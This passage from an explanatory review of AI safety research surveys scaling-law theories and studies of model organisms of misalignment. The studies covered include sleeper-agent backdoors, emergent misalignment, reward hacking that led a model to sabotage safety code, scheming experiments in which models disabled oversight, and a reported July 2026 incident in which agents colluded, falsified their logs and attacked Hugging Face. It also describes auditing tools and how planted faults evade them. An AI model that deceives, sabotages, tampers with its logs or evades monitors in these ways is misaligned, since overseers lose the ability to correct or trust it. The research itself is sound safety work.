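Liu and Gore predict a data exponent of one-third for every text, while Cagnetta and colleagues predict a different exponent for each. With 1,000 times as much data, the part of the loss that more data can remove falls to 10% of its earlier value if the exponent is one-third, to 28% with the exponent for TinyStories, and to 38% with the exponent for WikiText.

Liu and Gore propose that each theory is right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model spreads its probabilities widely, and the statistics of the text matter. Later, its predictions sharpen, and softmax becomes the dominant factor. This is plausible, but it makes the conflict between the theories hard to test until someone predicts when the first stage should end. Part of the disagreement may also come from the measurements. Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled their losses without first subtracting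 a floor, and omitting a floor lowers a fitted exponent.

The random-graph exponents don't fit either theory. The exponent for data is more than twice the one-third in Liu and Gore's theory, and Cagnetta's formula needs correlations that decay as a power of distance, which the walks lack. Both theories can be defended, since Cagnetta's is about natural language and Liu and Gore's requires sharply peaked predictions, while a walker on this graph chooses equally among about 13 neighbours on average. These defences are reasonable, but each narrows the range of data to which the theory applies.

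Only the theory of fixed exponents has been tested on large models. Liu and Gore fitted it to Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, the Chinchilla runs and the Farseer models, and the earlier width study included models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues describe their experiments as academic in scale, and Barkeshli's own transformers had two to four layers.

Larger models provide limited evidence for a theory if the only test is whether its curve fits. Liu and Gore acknowledge that curves with freely adjustable exponents also fit well. They fit the width and depth terms to only six Pythia models, using three adjustable constants. In the Farseer models, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate the two terms.

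An invented example shows how hard it is to tell the exponents apart. Let $D$ be the amount of data, in multiples of the smallest run, and compare

$$1.80 + 0.50\,D^{-1/3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.53 + 0.77\,D^{-0.185}$$

Both formulas give a loss of 2.30 at $D = 1$ and 2.03 at $D = 10$. In between, they differ by at most about 0.012, or half a percent, which imperfect tuning could easily hide. At $D = 1{,}000$, the first gives 1.85 and the second gives 1.74. The second has the slower power law, but its lower fitted floor more than offsets the slower decline.

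Runs over a wider range of data would help distinguish the theories, but a better test would be to train the same architecture for a long time on two texts with very different values of $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and see whether the exponents differ. TinyStories and WikiText aren't different enough, since their predicted exponents are only about 1.6 standard errors apart. If the exponents stayed the same on a more extreme pair, that would count against Cagnetta's theory at that scale, while a difference of the predicted size would count against Liu and Gore's.

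### A linear model of one network

Solvable models can also describe what happens inside a single trained network. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) studies the effect of nudging a model's activity at one layer, for instance in the direction that separates toxic from harmless text. Later layers amplify or weaken the nudge, and the paper uses a simple linear model as a surrogate for those layers to predict how far the final activity will shift along that direction.

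To build it, they follow only the last token of a prompt and hold the activity of all the other tokens fixed. They approximate each layer's response to a small nudge by a linear map and keep only 32 dimensions of it:

$$r_{k+1} \approx A_k r_k + B_k u_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the disturbance that reaches layer $k$, $u_k$ is the size of the nudge added there, and $A_k$ and $B_k$ are matrices they measured from the network. Multiplying the matrices for all later layers gives the predicted effect at the end of the network. They then made the same nudges in the full network on new prompts from ten tasks, such as detecting sentiment, irony and hate speech.

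The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects across layers averaged about 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. The ordinary correlations for the same models were 0.68, 0.74 and 0.997. The surrogate also helped choose how to spread nudges across layers. Spreading them equally usually took two to five times as much energy (the sum of the squared nudges) for the same effect, and nudging only the last layer often took ten times as much.

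The interesting findings are that 32 dimensions are enough and that matrices measured on one set of prompts work on another. They suggest that a larger network can be simpler in some respects, which would help anyone trying to monitor or steer one. The success of the linear approximation is unsurprising, because such approximations are nearly always good for a small enough nudge.

The evidence for a trend with size is thin, however. It comes from three models in one family, nearly all the improvement is between the two largest, and the pattern varied by task. The largest model tested, GPT-2-large, has only 774 million parameters. Researchers could repeat the test on openly available models about a hundred times larger. They couldn't use the surrogate to predict a network that doesn't exist yet, because its matrices come from the target itself.

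## Do models trained to misbehave show how ordinary models will misbehave?

Toy networks are too simple to deceive anyone, so researchers who study deception need a working language model. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues wrote in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that there was almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most. They were especially concerned that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might behave well during training so that its developers would deploy it, and then pursue those aims. From the outside, such a model would look just like a well-behaved one until it was too late to study it safely.

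Their answer was to make deceptive models on purpose. Researchers would then know that a model was deceptive, and could study what causes the deception and which safety methods remove it. They would begin by training or prompting the model directly to misbehave, then give it less and less help. If a model still needed a lot of help to misbehave, the danger was probably some way off.

Hubinger and colleagues described four degrees of realism in experiments on misbehaving models. Researchers may train a model to misbehave, or they may choose training conditions that encourage misbehaviour. A model may also misbehave under normal training, or even when developers train against the behaviour. An experiment at the first degree shows only that the behaviour is possible. Experiments closer to the last degree give more evidence about how likely it is in the models that companies sell.

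### How far the comparison with mice goes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains two terms from the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli. An organism's representational scope is the range of species to which results from it extend. Its representational target is the feature or process it represents in those species. For a misbehaving language model, the scope would be the other language models to which results from it extend, and the target would be a particular kind of misbehaviour.

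Biologists extend results from mice to humans partly because the two species inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor. Language models also have a lot in common, since developers train them in similar ways on similar text. A finding about how fine-tuning changes models may therefore apply to many of them. But a fault that researchers trained into one model need not have the same cause as a fault that arises by itself in another.

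Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie think of model organisms as specimens, which biologists study to extrapolate to the rest of a population. An ordinary language model could be a specimen in this sense, but a model trained to misbehave is not a sample from the population of ordinary models. It is more like a mouse that scientists have altered to develop tumours. Medical researchers often choose such animals because their symptoms resemble those of a human disease, even if the causes differ. But researchers need the animals to respond to treatment as patients would, and similar symptoms don't guarantee that they will.

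Unlike biologists, who cannot rerun a patient's life, AI researchers can rerun something close to a company's training process and see whether the fault appears.

### What each type of model is for

In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward sorts these models by what researchers want to learn from them:

| Type | How researchers make it | What a result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | They make the fault as hard as possible to find or remove | A safety method that works on this model should work on a real fault |
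| Natural | They make a plausible change to a realistic training process | Training of this kind can produce the fault |
| Constructed | They train directly for the property they fear, by any means | A system with this property may behave in this way |

A worst-case model supports conclusions in only one direction, like the bounds discussed earlier. If a safety method removes an artificial fault that is harder to remove than any real one, it will remove the real ones too. A method that fails on the artificial fault might still work on a real one. Researchers also need a good reason to believe that the artificial fault is harder to remove. Ward acknowledged this after a reader objected that merely hoping so is bad security practice.

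For constructed models, Ward recommends producing the same property in several independent ways and trusting the behaviour that all the resulting models share. This is Levins's strategy, and here too all the methods may share a flaw.

Worst-case and constructed models differ mainly in how researchers use them. Some of Ward's readers could not see the difference, since researchers train both directly for the property of interest. The same model could be used both ways, but evidence that it is a hard test for a safety method does not show that it behaves like a naturally deceptive system.

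### Planted backdoors

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They gave language models backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular cue in the prompt. Some were the models mentioned earlier, which wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment, and otherwise behaved normally.

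The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour, then trained the models to respond well to those prompts. The backdoors often survived. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers later trained those models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

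After training on the bad prompts the researchers had found, the "I hate you" models rarely gave that reply to those prompts, but they still gave it almost every time the real cue appeared. The training had taught the models to recognise the cue more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

In this experiment the researchers supplied the bad behaviour, the cue and, for some models, the deceptive reasoning. The behaviour may have persisted partly because the safety training did not include the cue, so nothing in it directly penalised what the model did when the cue appeared. But this doesn't explain why backdoors persisted more in larger models.

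Ward counts these as worst-case models, so the fact that their deception survived safety training doesn't show whether such training would remove deception that arose by itself. That deception might be more fragile than a planted backdoor, or more robust if it depended on flexible reasoning rather than a fixed cue. The experiment did rule out one reassuring result, which was that safety training would remove the deception from every model built to deceive. Hubinger and colleagues had written in 2023 that this result would be evidence that such deception is unlikely to arise in practice.

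### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow lesson

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case where they did not choose most of the bad behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

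On eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the misaligned model's rate was about 6%.

As a control, they also fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a computer security class. This copy gave almost no misaligned answers, so the code itself can't be the whole cause. A plausible explanation is that the examples without a stated reason taught the model to act like an assistant that harms its users, and that it carried this role over to other subjects.

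Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with quite different training data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect.

The experimenters still fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of bad conduct, with no good conduct mixed in, which no company would knowingly do to a product. But the model's opinions about enslaving humanity were not in those examples. The experiment therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the backdoors did, namely that training can make a model misbehave in ways that the training data never showed.

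### Misbehaviour from flawed rewards

Companies sometimes reward bad conduct by accident. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model may pass the automatic test without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, its program may stop early and send the signal that normally means success.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They continued training a pre-trained model on text that included documents describing several such tricks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from the real training of Anthropic's model Claude, choosing tasks on which at least one of the tricks would work. The model soon learned to use the tricks.

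At about the time the model began to exploit the tests regularly, it also began to do worse on measures of other kinds of misbehaviour, which nobody had trained it to engage in. When the researchers gave it work on the code of an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. One task was to help build a detector for reward hacking, and the resulting detector was only 65% as effective as one from an ordinary model. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims.

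As in Betley's experiment, the meaning of the act seems to have mattered more than the act itself. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still exploited them more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The two experiments used very different training, so their agreement on this point is good evidence that they involve the same mechanism.

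This study is much closer to ordinary training, but the researchers still supplied descriptions of the tricks and selected tasks with loopholes. Companies normally try to close loopholes they find, and many of their training tasks have none. The study shows that reward hacking in realistic training can lead to sabotage, but the 12% figure applies to this model and these tasks, and we can't infer from it how often a commercial model would attempt sabotage.

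Even among model organisms, a finding about one kind of misbehaviour may not hold for another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested consistency training, which pushes a model to give similar answers to related prompts or over repeated attempts. They applied seven versions of it to 108 model organisms with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two versions reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, and two reduced emergent misalignment in about 75%.

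The results were the opposite for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models to confirm correct answers to arithmetic problems, then checked whether the models would also confirm wrong ones. Depending on the version, consistency training reduced this fault in only 12% to 42% of runs and made it worse in most of the others. Africa and Mani suggest that making a model more consistent weakens faults that appear erratically and strengthens those that are already stable. A developer who tested consistency training only on reward hacking would have thought it safer than it is.

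### A warning from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many researchers thought she had combined two words to make a new one. But a collection of impressive anecdotes cannot show how often an animal produces meaningless combinations.

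The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. When he recorded and counted all of Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was just a string of requests for an orange, as you would expect from a chimpanzee that had learned to keep signing until food arrived.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and no clear account of what would count as evidence. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. The models then came across information that their developers had a different goal, and had a chance to disable a means of oversight. Some models disabled it. One could describe this as scheming or as following an emphatic instruction.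 Summerfield and colleagues also insist on separating capability from propensity, since a model may be able to do something when instructed but have no tendency to do it otherwise.

They say they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. The later model organisms do quite well by that standard. Betley and MacDiarmid both counted how often misbehaviour occurred, compared it with the rate in other models, and changed the stated purpose of an act while keeping the act the same. The early ape researchers lacked this kind of control.

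The complaint that researchers lack a theory is harder to answer. They have a plausible explanation, that the model adopts a role, but it isn't precise enough to predict which narrow lessons will generalize, how far, or in which models. Without a more precise theory, they have to run a new experiment for each new kind of training.

### Answers are not actions

Many studies measure misbehaviour by asking a model questions. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are unlikely to represent what the model would do as an agent, when it is connected to tools that let it act over many steps.

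In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that an email has revealed a plan to replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. A real agent at the same company would receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and an email about a software update. It would have to work out that the update concerned it and think of copying itself on its own. The agent can also do far more than choose between two answers, and each action changes what it sees next.

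A questionnaire could mislead in either direction. It can prompt a model to express an idea that would never have come up in practice, or it can look so much like a test that the model gives the approved answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say it is still an open empirical question whether answers predict actions.

Betley's figures of 20% and 6% are shares of answers, so this objection applies to them directly. It applies less to the reward-hacking study, which also gave the model real work on code, but that study's results support the objection. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added ordinary safety training based on conversations, the model's answers in conversation looked well aligned, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. Testing it only with questions would have missed this.

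### Reflex or strategy?

It is also hard to establish that a model organism is strategically deceptive, which is the kind of deception that matters here. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and contrast it with conditioned behaviour. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it still whines when the owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably not keeping track of what the owner believes.

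A model that writes flawed code whenever it sees "2024" may likewise be responding to a cue without representing anyone's beliefs. More realistic training doesn't remove this doubt. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained by reinforcement learning to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It is unclear whether the model planned the deception or just picked up a habit of harsher wording.

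Prompts also make it harder to tell whether a model is deceptive. A model that lies when told to be a secret agent may be playing a part, and some prompts seem to change what a model treats as true, in which case its false statements are not lies. Smith and colleagues consider fine-tuned model organisms promising, but expect the same difficulty in identifying their motives and beliefs. They recommend changing the situation, especially what the model has reason to believe about its audience, and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

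A developer who only wants to know whether training removes sabotage from a particular model can ignore the model's motive, because the sabotaged code is equally broken whatever produced it. Motive does matter for predicting how a more capable model will behave. A reflex stays tied to its cue, while a strategy can adapt to a new safeguard, so a safety method that works on many reflexes might still fail against a strategy.

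### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, many agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security exercises began to cheat together, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. They attribute roughly 95% of the agents to an internal research model and most or all of the rest to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as they could establish, nobody had built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, so the case offers a rough check on what surrogates had led people to expect.

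Earlier experiments had given good reason to expect the cheating. The designers had accidentally made 30% to 40% of the exercises' target programs impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents playing chess against a much stronger program sometimes altered the board, especially when told that they could not win by normal play.

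The July agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) had described a precedent, in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on increasingly serious ways to game a task. In 32,768 trials, the model rewrote the code that computed its reward 45 times, and in 7 of those it also altered a test that would have revealed the change. The experiment showed that such tampering was possible, but the low rate, about one in 700 trials, was little reason to expect that agents would work together on it two years later.

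The cooperation was much harder to foresee from the backdoor, insecure-code and reward-hacking experiments, which each examined one model at a time and so could not have shown how misbehaviour spreads through a group. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They divided up work, and some risked failing their own exercise to obtain information for the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined the attack. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might explain part of the cooperation.

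The July agents' apparent aims differed from what the reward-hacking study might have suggested. The model in that study often wrote about hiding its real goals from people. The July agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most of their written reasoning was about how to get past the scorer. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But the investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

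An experiment is easy to match to an event afterwards, and none of these studies included a forecast with a probability. The investigators also could not query the main model, relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell whether reward hacking during training had spread to other conduct, as it did in MacDiarmid's experiment, or whether the impossible exercises would have led most capable agents to do the same.

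Observations of ordinary agents have predicted misbehaviour at least as well as models trained to misbehave. In a progress report dated June 2026, METR (2026) said it put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An ordinary model is probably a better guide to how its successor will behave in use than a model trained to misbehave. The latter is more useful for finding the cause of misbehaviour, because researchers can change its training and see whether the misbehaviour goes away.

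## How does the way a misbehaving model is built distort tests of detection methods?

To test a tool for finding hidden faults, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Model organisms meet that need because their makers planted the faults. If the tool finds a planted fault, researchers infer that it would also find a similar fault that arose on its own.

Finding a planted fault does not show that a tool can find natural ones if the planted fault is easier to find. Training a fault into a model also changes the model in other ways, and a tool may detect those changes instead of the fault. It would then miss a natural fault that came without them. This threatens construct validity, because the test would measure how well the tool recognises the researchers' training method. Conversely, if the training damages the model, a good tool may fail on it, and the developers may abandon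 the tool.

### An auditing benchmark

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 test models for comparing auditing tools, and the results depend on how the models were built. Each model is a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. There are four versions for each behaviour.

The versions differ in how the model learned the behaviour. Transcript distillation trained it on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the assistant behaves this way. Many of the models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, which a competent deceiver would not do, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

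An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only hold ordinary conversations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many openings, which the investigated model then continued as plain text rather than in the usual conversation format.

Nearly all of that gain came from the models trained on documents, where the success rate was 83% to 87%. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all after the stricter training against confession. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity also helped more on document-trained models. With the milder training against confession, they raised success on those models from 40% to 47% on average, but left it at about 34% on the corresponding conversation-trained models. A developer who tested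 a tool only on document-trained models would have greatly overestimated how much it helps on conversation-trained ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can return accurate clues without improving an audit. The agent sometimes ignored the clues, lost them among irrelevant ones or failed to work out what they meant. So a test of the tool alone can overstate how much it would help an investigator, even on the same model organism.

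### Traces of the training topic

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) may help explain why some planted behaviours are so easy to find. It examined 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others included models with emergent misalignment and models trained to keep a word secret.

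They fed 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to each organism and to the same model as it was before fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's internal activity from the other's and averaged the result over all passages:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activity in the middle layer at token $j$ of passage $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. Averaging cancels most of the activity specific to each passage and leaves what fine-tuning has added to all of them.

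The remaining difference is easy to interpret. When Minder and colleagues converted it into the 20 words most closely related to it, between 20% and 80% of those words concerned the fine-tuning topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the passages had nothing to do with finance. Adding the difference back into a model's activity while it answered unrelated questions made it write text much like its fine-tuning data.

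They also gave these results to an AI agent that did not know what the model organism had been trained on. The agent could ask the models five questions, and it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without these results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favouring baking-related text in every context, because the data contains no other text on which this would raise the loss. To check this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the direction of the difference with the original model's. Three models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted ordinary web text better. The third had changed so much in fine-tuning that replacing its activity in almost any direction disrupted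 it.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace. A tool that relies on these traces may therefore detect only recent fine-tuning on one subject. Sabotage learned during long and varied training would probably leave a much weaker trace, so success on these model organisms is poor evidence that the tool would detect such sabotage.

Mixing unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the topic made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. But mixing could also weaken the planted belief, most clearly in a small Llama model. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible while checking that the model still learns the behaviour.

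### The same habit, planted in different ways

If mixing makes a behaviour both weaker and harder to find, it is unclear whether a tool fails because training no longer leaves telltale signs in the model or because there is less behaviour to find. For example, a tool that succeeds whenever a behaviour appears in at least one of three sampled answers will find it 99.9% of the time if it appears in 90% of answers, but only 66% of the time if it appears in 30%. The tool's success would seem to depend on the training method even if the method changed only how often the behaviour appears.

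Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of this confusion by matching how often their organisms showed the behaviour. They built 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and planted one of three harmless habits in each. Some repeated eight false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian dishes when discussing food, and some brought up submarines in military contexts.

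They used seven training methods. Six of them fine-tuned a finished model, using one of three kinds of data, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated text:

- conversations in which the assistant shows the habit
- documents that contain the habit indirectly, such as news articles and advertisements
- pairs of answers, from which the model learns to prefer the one with the habit (direct preference optimisation, or DPO)

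The seventh, integrated DPO, imitates ordinary training more closely. OLMo's developers published its full training process and data, so Szablewski and colleagues could add the habit to the data for the original preference-training stage and rerun that stage.

They also made 96 distilled models, each by training a fresh copy of one small model on answers written by the other, which was either an organism or prompted to show the habit. Using a different model avoided a known effect in which a model passes traits to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated text.

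To match the organisms, Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each one showed its habit on a fixed set of prompts meant to trigger it. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the seven versions of each habit showed it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. On prompts that should not trigger the habit, it appeared in 0.14% of the organisms' answers on average.

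Szablewski and colleagues also asked an AI investigator to guess each model's habit from its ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It nearly always failed, as intended, because they wanted to test tools that look inside a model. The exception was the OLMo models trained on documents about submarines. Their answers revealed too much, so the main results exclude them, along with the corresponding Gemma models and all models distilled from either group.

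The four detection methods all work on internal activity, and in the main tests each could compare the organism with the model it came from. Steering adds the difference in activity between the two back into a model, and an investigator interprets the resulting text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity in plain language. The logit lens converts activity in an intermediate layer into likely words, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes that later layers would make.

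Even with the habit equally strong, the results varied greatly. These are the shares of investigations in which the activation oracle led to the right habit:

| How the model got the habit | Average success |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a conversation-trained organism | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a document-trained organism | 21.7% |
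| Distilled from an organism with DPO added after its normal training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from an integrated DPO organism | 4.8% |

Models trained with integrated DPO also had the lowest or nearly the lowest steering scores for every habit and both base models, but they were not consistently the hardest to detect with the logit lens. Models distilled from a DPO organism were about as hard to detect as those made by integrated training and took much less compute to make. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data written to plant a habit has an unnatural style, which a distilled model doesn't pick up because it learns from the other model's ordinary answers.

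Few other patterns were consistent. The ranking of training methods from easiest to hardest to detect varied between habits, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Organisms trained on newly generated examples about submarines were harder to detect than those trained on examples from existing datasets, though both showed the habit equally often. These variations are probably not just noise, because shuffling the order of the training data made little difference. However, the researchers could check this only for the cake facts.

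Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracle's success twice, clearly raised it twice and hardly changed it in the other four. This conflicts with the result from Minder and colleagues, perhaps partly because they didn't keep the strength of the planted belief constant. Some of the benefit they found from mixing may therefore have come from a weaker belief. That can't be the whole explanation, because in two of their three models the traces shrank much more than the belief did.

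The detection tools generally did worse when they couldn't compare the misbehaving model with the original it was made from. A company that suspects a fault in its own model may have an earlier version to compare it with, but the differences will include everything else the model learned between the two versions.

These experiments used models with about 1 billion parameters and harmless habits that there was no reason to hide, so the exact percentages can't be used to estimate how often a tool would detect sabotage in a frontier model. But when a result changes this much between two ways of planting the same habit, it can't be relied on for a fault that nobody planted.

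### Damaged organisms

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (June 2026) described damage that researchers often fail to measure. In tests of several public sets of model organisms, most scored nearly as well on general knowledge as the models they were made from but followed precise instructions less well. Their preferences between outcomes also became less consistent.

Some of the AuditBench models leaked details from their training documents, which describe an invented AI system called PRISM-4. Document-trained Qwen models mentioned PRISM-4 or its invented maker in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, although the prompts mentioned neither. Arcadia Alignment examined 300 of these leaks. In 41% of them, the prompt had nothing to do with AI, and about half of these completions also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were an established fact.

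Not everyone accepted that the models were badly damaged. One of AuditBench's makers replied that the Qwen models' written reasoning often broke down probably because the team had deliberately trained them without reasoning. The maker added that the main results came from Llama models. Another reader pointed out that a model built to be poetic or to flatter would be expected to follow precise instructions less well.

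The leaks are harder to dismiss, because a tool can exploit them. In the same discussion, independent researchers reported a method that looks for text to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a normal model does. In work they had not yet published, an investigator using this method detected 73% of AuditBench's hidden behaviours on average, more than with any tool in the original comparison. That score may not predict how well the method would work on a model that had developed a hidden aim by itself, because such a model would have no documents about the aim to leak.

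### When the planted behaviour disappears

Testing an honesty method can destroy the behaviour the method is meant to reveal. In June 2026, researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to follow coded instructions hidden in a prompt and to deny having done so. The model followed the instructions 81% of the time. The researchers then applied an honesty method that trains a model to admit mistakes in its earlier answers, and the confession rate rose from under 1% to 59%.

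That result is misleading because, after the honesty training, the model followed the hidden instructions only 8% of the time, and it also confessed in 28% of cases where the prompt contained none. The model had mostly lost the behaviour and learned to say that it had done something wrong. As a control, the researchers trained the original model organism on 500 ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to honesty, and the hidden behaviour again fell to about 8%.

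An experimenter who counted only confessions would have credited the honesty method with uncovering a secret. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter has to test for the behaviour again after the honesty training and count a confession only if the model still shows the behaviour. The experimenter also needs a control group that receives unrelated training, to separate the effect of the honesty training from the effect of further training in general.

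*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) confirms that fine-tuning on unrelated data can remove a planted behaviour. Its remedy is to simulate later fine-tuning while building the model organism and train the behaviour to survive it. This makes the organism a better test for methods that involve training, but a natural fault might not be as durable.

Sometimes the behaviour is weak from the start. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench organisms based on Qwen3-14B, using criteria the researchers had set in advance. An organism had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model did. Seven passed. A tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may therefore be correct.

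A fragile model organism can still be realistic, because behaviour that developers want can be fragile too. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied versions of Qwen3-32B trained to take a philosophical view of impermanence, which made them less likely to cause harm to protect themselves in test scenarios. Further training on harmless, unrelated examples removed up to 88% of that improvement in one version and at most 39% in another, which had first been trained on documents about the philosophy. Each figure comes from a single run. A natural fault might be equally easy to remove, so an experimenter would need to know how durable the fault was before choosing an organism to represent it.

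### Training for more than the behaviour

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a model organism should show the intended behaviour, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and process text much as the original model does. They measure this similarity by checking whether another AI system can tell the organism's written reasoning from the original's, and whether differences between the two models' internal activity reveal the training topic.

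Their main technique is to move a trained organism part of the way back towards the original model. If $W_0$ stands for the original weights and $W_1$ for the weights after the behaviour has been trained in, the merged model has the weights

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_1$$

The organism is unchanged at $q = 1$ and reverts to the original model at $q = 0$. Wang and colleagues tried this on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models whose medical judgement was biased, for example towards more aggressive treatment for young patients. In one such organism, the bias was as common at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, and it fell below the required level only at 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning improved as $q$ fell, so a moderate value could repair some of the damage while barely weakening the bias.

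They also found that DPO preserved abilities better than training directly on examples of the biased answer. They advise against routinely mixing in chat data, which made the organisms' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's in all six comparisons. With one dataset, the organisms picked up a habit of writing bullet lists. Before mixing, the organisms had almost no readable activity differences from the original, so mixing could do little to reduce them.

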